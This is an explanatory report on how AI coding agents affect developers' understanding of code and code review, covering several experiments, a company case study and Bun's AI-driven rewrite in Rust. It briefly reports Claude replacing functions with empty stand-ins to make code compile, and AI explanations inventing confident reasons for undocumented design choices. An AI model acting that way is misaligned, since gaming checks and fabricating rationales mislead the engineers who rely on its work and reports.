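These findings concern single methods, blocks of code that do one job each. A person can reread one in a minute, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task. The chat also used a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers hosted themselves with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten trials, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone, so people had to step in, and they probably learned something by doing so. With a stronger model, they would have to step in much less often, but the code might also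 be closer to what they expect and so easier to follow. Oertel and colleagues mention both possibilities but cannot tell from their experiment which is right.

The volunteers did not know a test was coming, which may have made the difference larger than it would be at work. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in which people who moved mental work onto an outside aid did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost vanished when people had to use the aid but knew about the test beforehand. An engineer who knows she will have to fix the code later may likewise read it more carefully than a volunteer who expects no test.

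### Why other experiments give different answers

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn a new tool while an AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 developers, 48 of whom had been coding for at least four years, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was able to write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

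The developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people in it spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted people into six patterns of use. People scored well in the three patterns where they asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations along with the code, and poorly where they handed the work over to the assistant.

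A developer's score on this quiz may not show how well she knows her own program. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested people on their own code and compared two kinds of AI help. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses with a 5-by-5 board and two moves per turn. One group worked with an agent that edited the files directly. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short answers or generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

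Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions that another AI model had written about that student's code. The questions asked which functions or elements the code contained, what a piece of it was for, or how the site would behave if a line changed. The agent group had finished faster and with better results, but understood its code much less well. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. The gap appeared in every type of question except those about the effect of a change. This exception deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because predicting the effect of a change is closest to what a maintainer or a reviewer has to do.

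How well the first version of the website worked barely predicted how well its owner understood it. When Balepur and colleagues added website quality to their model of comprehension, the model explained 42% of the variation, up from 40%. When they used the agent, students with little background in web programming produced sites as accurate as those of stronger students but understood them less. An employer or teacher who sees only the finished site can't tell the two groups apart.

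Students who reviewed the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them without reading them, but less than the average chatbot user. Only seven students reviewed this way, and they also scored higher on the background quiz, so careful reading may explain only part of the difference. The students knew that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it. One student said they rarely reviewed the edits, despite thinking that this would be harmful in the long run.

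Oertel and colleagues describe two smaller experiments that seem more reassuring. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2026), Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people tasks in an existing code base. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their comprehension, and those who checked its work often understood more. Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) compared 21 developers with and without AI and found no major difference in comprehension. But developers who let the AI lead did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned to other tasks.

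| Experiment | Help from the AI | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues, 35 people | Chat that could write the whole method | Faults in the person's own solution | Somewhat lower than for self-written code |
| Shen and Tamkin, 52 people | Chat that could write the whole solution | A library that was new to them | 50% with AI, 67% without |
| Balepur and colleagues, 54 people | Agent, compared with a chatbot limited to snippets | The person's own website | Much lower with the agent |
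| Qiao and colleagues, 15 people | Coding assistant | An existing code base | No improvement |
| Alakmeh and colleagues, 21 people | AI, compared with none | Comprehension and transfer | No major difference on average |

Part of the disagreement comes from the task. In an existing code base, people have to read other people's code with or without an assistant, so there is less code of their own that they would know better. But with a new library, each line a person writes may teach her something. The tool matters too. The participants at Rostock had to move code from a chat into their program and often had to correct it, and they lost little understanding. Students using Balepur's agent did not have to do this work, and they lost a lot. The two experiments used different tests, so the sizes of the losses cannot be compared directly, but both found a loss.

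The effect of an AI assistant on learning probably depends on how people use it, so a group average can hide opposite effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained after a week, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. In trials by Liu and colleagues with a total of 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

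These contrasts are weaker evidence than they look, because in each case people chose how to use the AI. Balepur and colleagues did assign the tool at random, so their result is better evidence about causes. An experiment with 15 or 21 participants can also easily miss a real loss of moderate size, so a finding of no major difference is weak evidence against the larger studies.

The pattern extends beyond programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025) with 117 essay writers. ChatGPT improved the essays, but the researchers detected no difference in what the writers had learned. A good essay, like a working website, is poor evidence of what its author knows. The programmers had tests to show them when the code was wrong, but essay writers usually have no equivalent.

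### What a team loses

All of these experiments tested people individually, soon after they did the work. But a shop's payment system may run for ten years while the people who work on it come and go. One engineer's failure to understand the code matters only when nobody else on the team understands it.

Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two kinds of debt that a team can build up even when its code is tidy. Cognitive debt is a shortfall in understanding, which Storey attributes to the team as a whole. Intent debt is the loss of the reasons and goals behind the design.

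The gift-card code can illustrate all three. If the agent has copied the rule for old balances into three files, the code has technical debt, because anyone who changes the rule must find every copy. If nobody at the shop knows that a balance can be ten minutes old during an outage, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody knows whether ten minutes was a deliberate choice that the finance team accepted, the team has intent debt. The engineer can have the agent merge the copies this afternoon, and she can learn about the ten minutes by reading the code, but she can't learn the reason for it that way. If the agent picked the number by itself, perhaps no person ever had a reason for it.

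Storey wants teams to write down decisions when they make them, since they can be hard or impossible to recover later. She also describes how the debts make each other worse. A newcomer who can't find out what a system is for will misunderstand it, then make poor changes that leave the code messier and harder to understand. AI may shift the balance between the debts. It can tidy code and write tests, which reduces technical debt, but it also produces code faster than a team can take it in. A team that tracks only code quality would then see things improving.

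Storey's student team could no longer explain its own product by the eighth week. It mistakenly blamed only messy code, when it had also failed to write down the reasons for its decisions. The students had a sensible reason to hurry, because the course was about entrepreneurship and they wanted quick feedback on their ideas. Storey grants that a team may take on cognitive debt deliberately, much as a business takes out a loan. If the students had thrown the product away in week seven, the debt would not have harmed them.

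Nobody measured what the students understood at any point, but Storey offers signs that a team could watch for, such as developers avoiding parts of the system, newcomers taking long to settle in, or only one person being able to answer questions about a component. The most telling sign is probably a change whose effects surprise the person who made it, because it shows that they predicted wrongly from their mental model. The other signs have many possible causes, such as bad management or a dull product.

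### What practitioners report

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) collected 76 articles, posts, reports and preprints from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly by practising engineers. They looked at what the writers thought caused a loss of understanding, what its effects were and what helped.

A recurring complaint is that the loss of understanding stays hidden while the code runs, the tests pass and customers get new features, and becomes apparent only when something breaks or someone wants a change. One writer contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of the product they no longer trust, or who cannot explain code they submitted. The causes they name include deadlines, managers who reward speed, and the polish of AI-written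 code, which can make it seem as if somebody has already thought it through.

Most of the recommended remedies are old habits that AI has made easier to drop. Writers recommend keeping changes small, writing down the reasons for decisions, working in pairs, and holding sessions in which people explain code they did not write. Some would bar developers from merging changes they cannot explain, and in one setup the agent quizzes the developer before the code is accepted. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using such scores to judge individuals, because people who fear for their jobs would have good reason to hide what they don't know.

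None of this shows how common the problem is, and the reviewers don't claim it does. Their main search looked for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it was unlikely to find engineers whose work with AI was going well. Many of the sources also respond to a February 2026 post by Storey, who co-wrote the review. The reviewers reduced this problem by leaving out pieces that merely repeated her position, but the 76 sources still share a vocabulary and can't be treated as independent observations. The review also contains no test of any remedy.

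The accounts in the review mostly describe a debt that builds up unnoticed, but Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, found people who took it on knowingly. They interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations who build AI agents for software work, most of them at large technology companies, and then surveyed 80 more. Several had accepted code they did not understand because it ran and they had to move on. One knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" and saw no choice but to carry on. Another said you have no way to begin when you later want to restructure such code.

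These reports are compatible with the review's description of the debt as hidden, because a team can know that it has not read the code without knowing where the problems are or how serious they will be. The person who spoke of a landmine could not say where it was. The comparison with a loan therefore somewhat understates the problem, since a borrower normally knows how much they owe.

Some teams in Lyu's study no longer try to understand the code AI wrote for them. When a fault appears, they have an AI system find and repair the cause, then rerun the old tests. Lyu and colleagues say that this bypasses the debt without reducing it and makes the team more dependent on AI. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated the approach effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices. The respondents know agents better than most people, but they were rating their own practice, and "effective"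 may mean only that the repair usually works.

One interviewee went further and proposed keeping the specifications, tests and tools and letting the AI rewrite the program when needed. Naur also preferred to discard a program that nobody understood, but he expected a new team to gain its own understanding by writing the next one, whereas under this proposal no one would. The team could do without knowledge of the code only if its specification contained everything that mattered, which means it could tolerate cognitive debt only if it had no intent debt. The shop, for example, would have to write down both the Friday refunds and the ten-minute limit.

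### Whether anyone ever understood a large system

Many engineers think the worry about people not understanding AI-written code is exaggerated. Nobody understood all of a large system before AI either. Companies run programs whose authors left years ago, and developers have long used libraries whose code they never read and solutions they copied from the internet.

Storey agrees with all of this and cites field research from the 1980s that found the same. Between them, a team's members need to understand the system well enough to change it safely, but no one member has to understand all of it. She thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice. This is right, but there is another difference. When people wrote the code, at least one person had once understood each part reasonably well, and the team lost that knowledge as people forgot it or left. AI-written code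 can be as poorly understood from the start as old code whose author has left.

We don't know how often this happens. The Rostock participants understood their chat code much better than unseen code, so the comparison with abandoned code is too pessimistic for small pieces of work done with a chat. Balepur and colleagues found a larger loss with an agent, but they did not test their students on a stranger's website, so their results don't show how close the agent users came to knowing nothing. An engineer who skims a 400-line change for ten minutes is probably closer to knowing nothing about it.

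The reply also leaves out that a team used to know whom to ask about code. A library has maintainers, and a former colleague may answer a message. Storey lists losing track of who knows what as a sign of cognitive debt, which worsens when each developer consults an AI alone. The sensible person to ask about the gift-card code would be the engineer who approved it, but she may know no more than the person asking.

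### Asking the AI to explain

If the knowledge is in the code, an AI system can explain it whenever someone needs it. This is the best of the replies because it is often true. Agents can trace how a program works and answer questions about it in plain language. People learned most with AI in experiments where they asked it to explain things. A team might reasonably decide that its members don't need to remember what they can look up in a minute.

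Asking an AI to explain its code does not guarantee understanding. In Balepur's study, the six students who had asked the agent to explain the code scored 63.5% on comprehension, while the 25 who had copied the task description into their prompts scored 65.4%. The difference is too small to be meaningful with so few students, and those who asked may have been the ones who were already lost, but the result does not suggest a large benefit. Students whose final code contained a higher proportion of comments also tended to understand it less well.

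An agent asked to explain code is better at saying what the code does than why it was written that way. It can correctly report from the gift-card code that balances last ten minutes when the database fails. If the engineer asks why ten minutes, and nobody recorded a reason, the agent can only suggest one that would fit. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that an AI will "invent a confident-sounding reason", which the practitioner considers worse than admitting ignorance. An engineer who believes such a reason may keep a limit that nobody wanted, or defend it to the finance team as policy.

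She also has to know what to ask, which was the problem for the colleague who had only the summary. When somebody proposes letting customers spend gift cards during an outage, a person who has written the code or studied it properly remembers the awkward cases.

Storey's own objection is that teams may generate explanations and documents without doing the thinking that makes them useful, so that they appear to understand and the debt becomes harder to see. This fear is reasonable, though it applies equally to human-written documents that nobody reads. It is a reason to check what people have understood, for example by having them predict what the code will do, rather than an argument against the explanations themselves.

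### Whether the code becomes harder to change

A manager may not care what her engineers can recall about a program if they can still change it. By that standard, the evidence is more favourable to AI. After their test, the students in Balepur's study had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own websites, all using only the limited chatbot. The students who had previously used an agent did no worse than the others, and their raw scores were slightly higher.

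Balepur and colleagues point out that the order reverses once they adjust for the quality of each student's first version. That adjustment shows only who would do better if both started from equally good code, but the starting code differed because of the agent. A team that adopts an agent gets both the better first version and the weaker understanding, and in this experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out.

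The students in the two-hour experiment made three small additions to a program they had finished that day. On a larger system, a better starting point might help for longer, because clean code is easier to extend. Or the lack of understanding might matter more, because a change in one place can break something far away. Storey's students ran into this second problem after about eight weeks, so the experiment was too short to show it.

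A team can lose something even when AI-written code is as maintainable as hand-written code. If developers who had never seen either program found the two equally easy to change, that would be a reason not to expect AI-written code to be a mess. But it would not measure the advantage of already knowing the code. People at Rostock needed 32.5 seconds to find a fault in code they had written and 87.2 seconds in code they had never seen. A team that stops taking in what its agents write gives up some of that advantage in its own product.

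## What happens to review when machines write more than people can read

A person can learn how code works by reviewing it, even if nobody on the team wrote it. If agents write most of the code, review may be the only time anyone on the team learns how its payment code works. Rising output also harms review more than any other step, because people read no faster than before.

### The two jobs of code review

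Code review both finds faults and spreads knowledge, but developers usually mention finding faults when asked what it is for. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes a 2013 study at Microsoft in which finding defects was developers' top answer, yet only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. The rest taught something, shared context, suggested a better approach or upheld the team's habits. Counting comments is a rough guide, since one comment about a serious fault may matter more than fifty about naming, and a reviewer can learn a lot without writing anything. Still, the count suggests that a tool that just catches bugs replaces only part of what reviewers do.

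Finding faults is easier to automate than spreading knowledge because a reviewer can hand over the result. If an AI reviewer reports that refunds fail when the connection drops, the engineer can confirm the fault and fix it, and the code improves even if she learns nothing else. This doesn't tell us how reliably AI reviewers find such faults. Spreading knowledge requires people to learn, and an AI reviewer can read all 400 lines of a change without anyone at the shop learning from it. If it writes an explanation, somebody still has to read and absorb it.

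Reviewing code is hard work. *Modern Code Review*, a course text, summarises research by Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) in which reviewers had to keep the existing system, the proposed change and the ideal solution in mind at once. They mostly read from the first file to the last when a change was under 175 lines, but jumped around in longer changes, for example by taking the easy parts first. The engineer at the shop spent ten minutes on 400 lines, a rate of 2,400 lines an hour.

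### How much a team can read

Suppose a software team has ten reviewers who each spend five hours a week on review and can carefully read 200 lines of code an hour. They can cover 10,000 lines a week. The team used to write 8,000 lines a week, but with agents it produces 20,000.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines produced per week | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Reviewing hours available | 50 | 50 |
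| Hours needed at 200 lines an hour | 40 | 100 |
| Largest share the team can read with care | 100% | 50% |
| Speed needed to read everything | 160 lines an hour | 400 lines an hour |

The speed of 200 lines an hour is an assumption, and a different speed would change the point where reviewers fall behind. Once they are behind, they can read at most half the code, read all of it twice as fast, or find another 50 hours a week. They could also refuse to merge unread code, but then the queue would grow by 10,000 lines every week.

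The team loses more knowledge than these figures show. When one person wrote the code and a colleague read it, two people knew each line. Now one person has read half of the lines and nobody has read the other half, although whoever gave the agent its task knows roughly what the code is for. An AI reviewer could check the unread 10,000 lines for faults, but still no person would have read them.

### One company that set out to double its output

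In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

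They estimated AI's effect on output with a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before she starts using AI and 26 afterwards. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 22. Her increase is 6 and theirs is 2, so the estimated effect of AI is 4 pull requests a month. The method is called "staggered" because developers started at different times, which helps to separate the effect of AI from events that affected everybody at once, such as the announcement. It assumes that, without AI, her output would have followed the same trend as her colleagues'. Output was flat before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but they chose when to start.

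Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 50% to AI, with a jump of roughly 12% when a developer started using it and further gains as use accumulated. The size of the effect is uncertain because two alternative methods gave smaller estimates that were not significant at the 5% level.

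The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Changes also got longer. Lines changed per developer rose about 2.4-fold, close to the 2.5-fold rise in the invented example. Review coverage, the share of changes that receive at least one review, moved in opposite directions for people and machines.

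| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The last row doesn't show how people's reviewing changed. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed changes with no written comment therefore rose from about 56% to about 70%. Many changes probably got less attention, since reviewers handled twice the load without writing more comments. But a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a small, sound change may need no comment.

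People at the company were still reviewing more pull requests than before. If the coverage and volume figures are for the same months, there were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. People reviewed about 89 of the earlier 100 and commented on about 39. They reviewed about 211 of the later 310 and commented on about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The company's engineers probably examined more code in total but knew a smaller share of what they shipped.

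Reviewers do not seem to have given code less scrutiny because an AI wrote it. After the announcement, changes the company labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of review, though *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds. Review coverage at the company seems to have fallen because there were more changes of every kind to review.

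These review figures are weaker evidence about causes than the output figures. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers only on the developers' own work, and reported coverage as a company-wide trend with no control group. Managers also altered the process late in the period, when they began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Overall waiting times improved in 2026 because fewer changes went through human review, but the slowest tenth of changes that received human comments still took about 73 hours or more, compared with about 63 before output rose.

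### What a steady revert rate shows

He and colleagues found no clear sign that this drop in human review let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. They also checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of merging a change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes. But the same authors also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, and the remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

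The steady figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated review may have kept them steady by catching many of the faults that people used to catch. It is harder to draw conclusions about slower damage, because developers don't revert a change until they notice something wrong with it. The shop's gift-card code, for example, would seem fine until the database failed. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. The researchers could not see the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

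The revert rate is an even weaker measure of understanding. He and colleagues did not test what any developer knew about the code, and a loss of understanding can go unnoticed for as long as the product works.

The company was also an unusually good place to try this. It did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code bases, where AI adoption raised output by about 44%, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. He and his colleagues therefore treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an average. That makes sense for the gain in output, but it is harder to say how reviews would differ at an average company. With older code, AI might add less output and so put less pressure on reviewers. A company with the same rise in output but poorer automated checks might see more faults.

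The same calculation about limited reading time applies to journal referees and to lawyers who check AI-drafted contracts, but the reassuring part of the result may not. A software company can undo a change in minutes and count how often it does so, whereas a bad contract clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later.

### Who counts as a reviewer

The evidence from public projects is less consistent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and found that 61% had received no review. This figure alone is misleading because some projects review very little of anybody's work. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, 29% of the agent-written changes went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

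By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written changes in those projects and 31% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone who gives such an instruction has noticed a problem, but may not have judged the code as a whole.

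Researchers also disagree about the trend. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. Their approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of their records to 36.8% in the later half. From their first reviews to their latest, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, and cite the drop in comments as evidence. But better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

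Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human oversight was increasing. The share of agent-written changes merged into public projects without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu's result, since these figures measure only whether a human reviewed a change, and reviewers could be covering more changes while looking less closely at each one.

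How much independent review agent-written changes get also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of these changes, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code. If she counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones, but if she counts as the author, they get less. The shop's engineer is in this position. Like a reviewer, she hasn't seen the code before, but she also chose the task and wants it finished. A company that records her approval as an ordinary review will overstate how many people know the code.

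### What reviewers say

Records of approvals can't show how carefully people read, so researchers have also asked reviewers directly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, chosen mostly for their heavy review loads. They then invited a random sample of people there who comment on code to take a survey, and used 2,590 responses, about 9% of the number invited. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. They asked smaller groups of roughly 240 to 320 people to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted writing.

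| Compared with before AI-assisted writing | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| The change is too large | 60% | 13% |
| I review less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| The author cannot explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Review feels less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up with the code | 43% | 38% |

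Some interviewees welcomed a shift in review towards design and intent because AI tools had already dealt with the small problems. Others had made the shift because they no longer had time for lower-level questions. The answers on spreading knowledge were mixed. Most respondents saw less mentoring, but they were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code.

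Among people who had used AI for review or seen it used, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that people turn to the tools because their review load is heavy. This is plausible, so the result doesn't show that the tools fail to help.

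Respondents most often named two other measures as helpful: having authors check their own changes before asking for a review, and giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. Both move work back to the author. These are opinions, and nobody tested whether either measure improved the code. Survey respondents were also less negative than interviewees on some points. Heavy reviewers complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, but respondents in the wider sample said both had become less common.

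Agarwal and colleagues used a much broader and less controlled source, a collection of 38,709 public blog articles and Reddit threads. They had language models label a sample of 3,100, with a supporting quotation for each label. To balance the reading, they used one neutral AI coder, one that looked for harm from AI and one that looked for benefits. The researchers then used the labels to build a theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Three of those relationships are contested, including the effect of automated review on code quality.

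In this theory, much depends on how closely and how skillfully people review. A heavier load makes reviews shallower, so reviewers learn less about the code and are less able to review the next change. The theory also predicts that reviewers who concentrate on design will lose their grasp of the details even if they review attentively, which would be a problem for many of the 71%.

Agarwal and colleagues present all of this as a theory that others should test. Each of their 3,100 "opinions" is a document, so the total can't show how many developers hold a view. Keen early adopters and companies that sell review tools write more than their share of such material, and AI may have written some of it.

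### Whether people have to read the code

Programmers disagree about how to review code when machines write more than people can read. Some want people to read every line, some would choose what to read by risk, and a few companies have told their agents that nobody should review the code. None of the studies covered here randomly assigned code changes to these policies and later compared the faults and what the team knew, so the evidence on each policy is indirect.

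One strong argument for reading everything is that nobody can be sure which lines are dangerous without reading them. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in. A second argument is that people learn about a product by reviewing its code. Another interviewee called code review their main way of understanding what was happening in the product, so they hesitated to let an agent take it over. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which produces a free operating system, both require human review of every pull request.

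A rule can make people approve every change but can't make them read carefully, and the mail fault got past whatever review that change received. The growth of silent approvals at He's company is what one would expect if a strict rule stayed in place while the workload doubled. The policy can work if the team produces no more than it can read. For the shop, that means 10,000 lines a week, which is still 25% more than it wrote before agents. Few managers who have paid for the agents will like giving up the other 10,000 lines they could have produced.

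Osmani used to advise reading every line of generated code and now thinks this is unnecessary. He still wants every change to get some review, though an AI may do most of it, and he wants a person to be responsible for the decision to release it. He thinks how much a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and how hard it is to undo a failure the checks miss. A mistake on the shop's help page is easy to undo, while a double charge means refunds and angry customers. Osmani says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

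The case for reading by risk is that reviewers' attention is already scarce, and a team that doesn't choose where to direct it will use it badly. Many reviewers seem to agree. In Newman's survey, 57% had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% assess the risk first to decide how closely to read. Respondents ranked both about as helpful as setting aside more time. Google's review process, described in Abseil's guide to the company's engineering practice, is a partial precedent. Often one colleague checks that a change is correct, and the owner of that part of the code then decides, without studying each line, whether the change belongs there. The owner can skip the details only because the colleague has already gone through them.

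Risk is hard to judge beforehand. Reviewers used to read less closely when they trusted the author, but one of Newman's interviewees said every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's code. Risk can also change later. The gift-card code looks harmless while it only displays a balance, but it becomes payment code once someone lets customers spend gift cards during an outage. By then, there may be nobody at the shop who has ever read it, not even the person responsible for the decision.

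Even so, this policy fits the evidence best for a team that can't read everything, provided the team doesn't choose what to read by risk alone. The shop can use risk to judge where a fault would hurt most, but not which code its people need to know. Each week it could read 7,000 lines of code that handles payments, passwords and customer data, and use the remaining 3,000 of its 10,000 lines for code that somebody will soon have to change.

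According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM's instructions to agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The best argument for such a ban is that hurried reading gives a false sense of safety. The ban also means that the company has to build checks that work without human reviewers, and that its output no longer has to wait for people. It may change less in practice than it seems to, since many approvals elsewhere already come without a comment.

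The steady revert rate at He's company gives this position some support, because human review fell there without an obvious rise in faults. But people still reviewed 68% of the changes, and presumably caught some faults, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they reviewed none. A ban also gives up the second job of review and leaves everything to the specification and the tests. At the shop, somebody would have to anticipate a database failure during a refund and write a test for it, because nobody would see the code that handles it.

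## Checking results that nobody has read

A company that tells its AI agents that nobody will review their code needs another way to find out whether the code works. The usual substitutes are automated tests, review by other AI systems, and formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof that a result meets a stated requirement. A person can use any of these without reading the result, but someone first has to decide what to check for.

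| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Chosen inputs and the outputs they should give | The program gave those outputs on that occasion | Inputs that nobody tried |
| AI review | The change, with instructions on what to look for | The reviewer has no remaining objection | Faults that the reviewer cannot recognise |
| Formal verification | An exact statement, its assumptions and a proof | The statement follows from the assumptions in every case | Whether the statement is what people wanted |

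### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its first version was written in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Bun's developers sometimes freed memory too early, freed it twice or failed to free it, so the program leaked memory and occasionally crashed. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program can run.

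In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in May 2026. The translation took 11 days and cost roughly $165,000, using about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so he was reporting on his employer's product.

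He began by talking with Claude for about three hours about how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide, which he read over, and then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. In the workflows that followed, one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Claude had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before the program would start, and then worked through the failing tests.

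Sumner judged correctness mainly by Bun's existing tests, which could run against the new version unchanged because they were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. He merged the translation when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, after confirming that the tests were really running. That precaution was sensible because Claude had earlier replaced some functions with empty stand-ins when its goal was to get the code to compile.

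The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, and probably no human read most of them before the merge. One person skimming as fast as the shop's engineer skimmed her 400 lines would need 420 hours, and 11 days have only 264. Sumner says he read a lot of the code next to the Zig original but gives no figure. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and when a fault kept recurring, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

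### Faults that the tests missed

By July 8, the team had fixed all 19 known faults introduced by the translation. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an internal check also performed a necessary step, adding a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but Rust drops this kind from the version that users get, so the step was missing there even though the developers' own version still worked.

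In another case, Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no project in the tests did.

Tests can also miss faults that show up only under unusual patterns of use. Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which makes them, rather than the compiler, responsible for some of the memory rules. A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit that counted 13,365 of these blocks. Its first recommendation was to repair faulty functions that Rust treated as safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises an outside report of one such function, which could leave the program pointing to memory it had already released.

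The port has since been widely used. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adopted it in June and barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased version in his own copy. The cloud company Prisma had run into memory leaks with the Zig version, and in its tests Bun's pool of database connections failed to recover after a pause. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who says the Rust version handled the same problems perfectly, and Prisma then launched a public beta on it. The general release followed on August 20 with *Bun 1.4* (2026).

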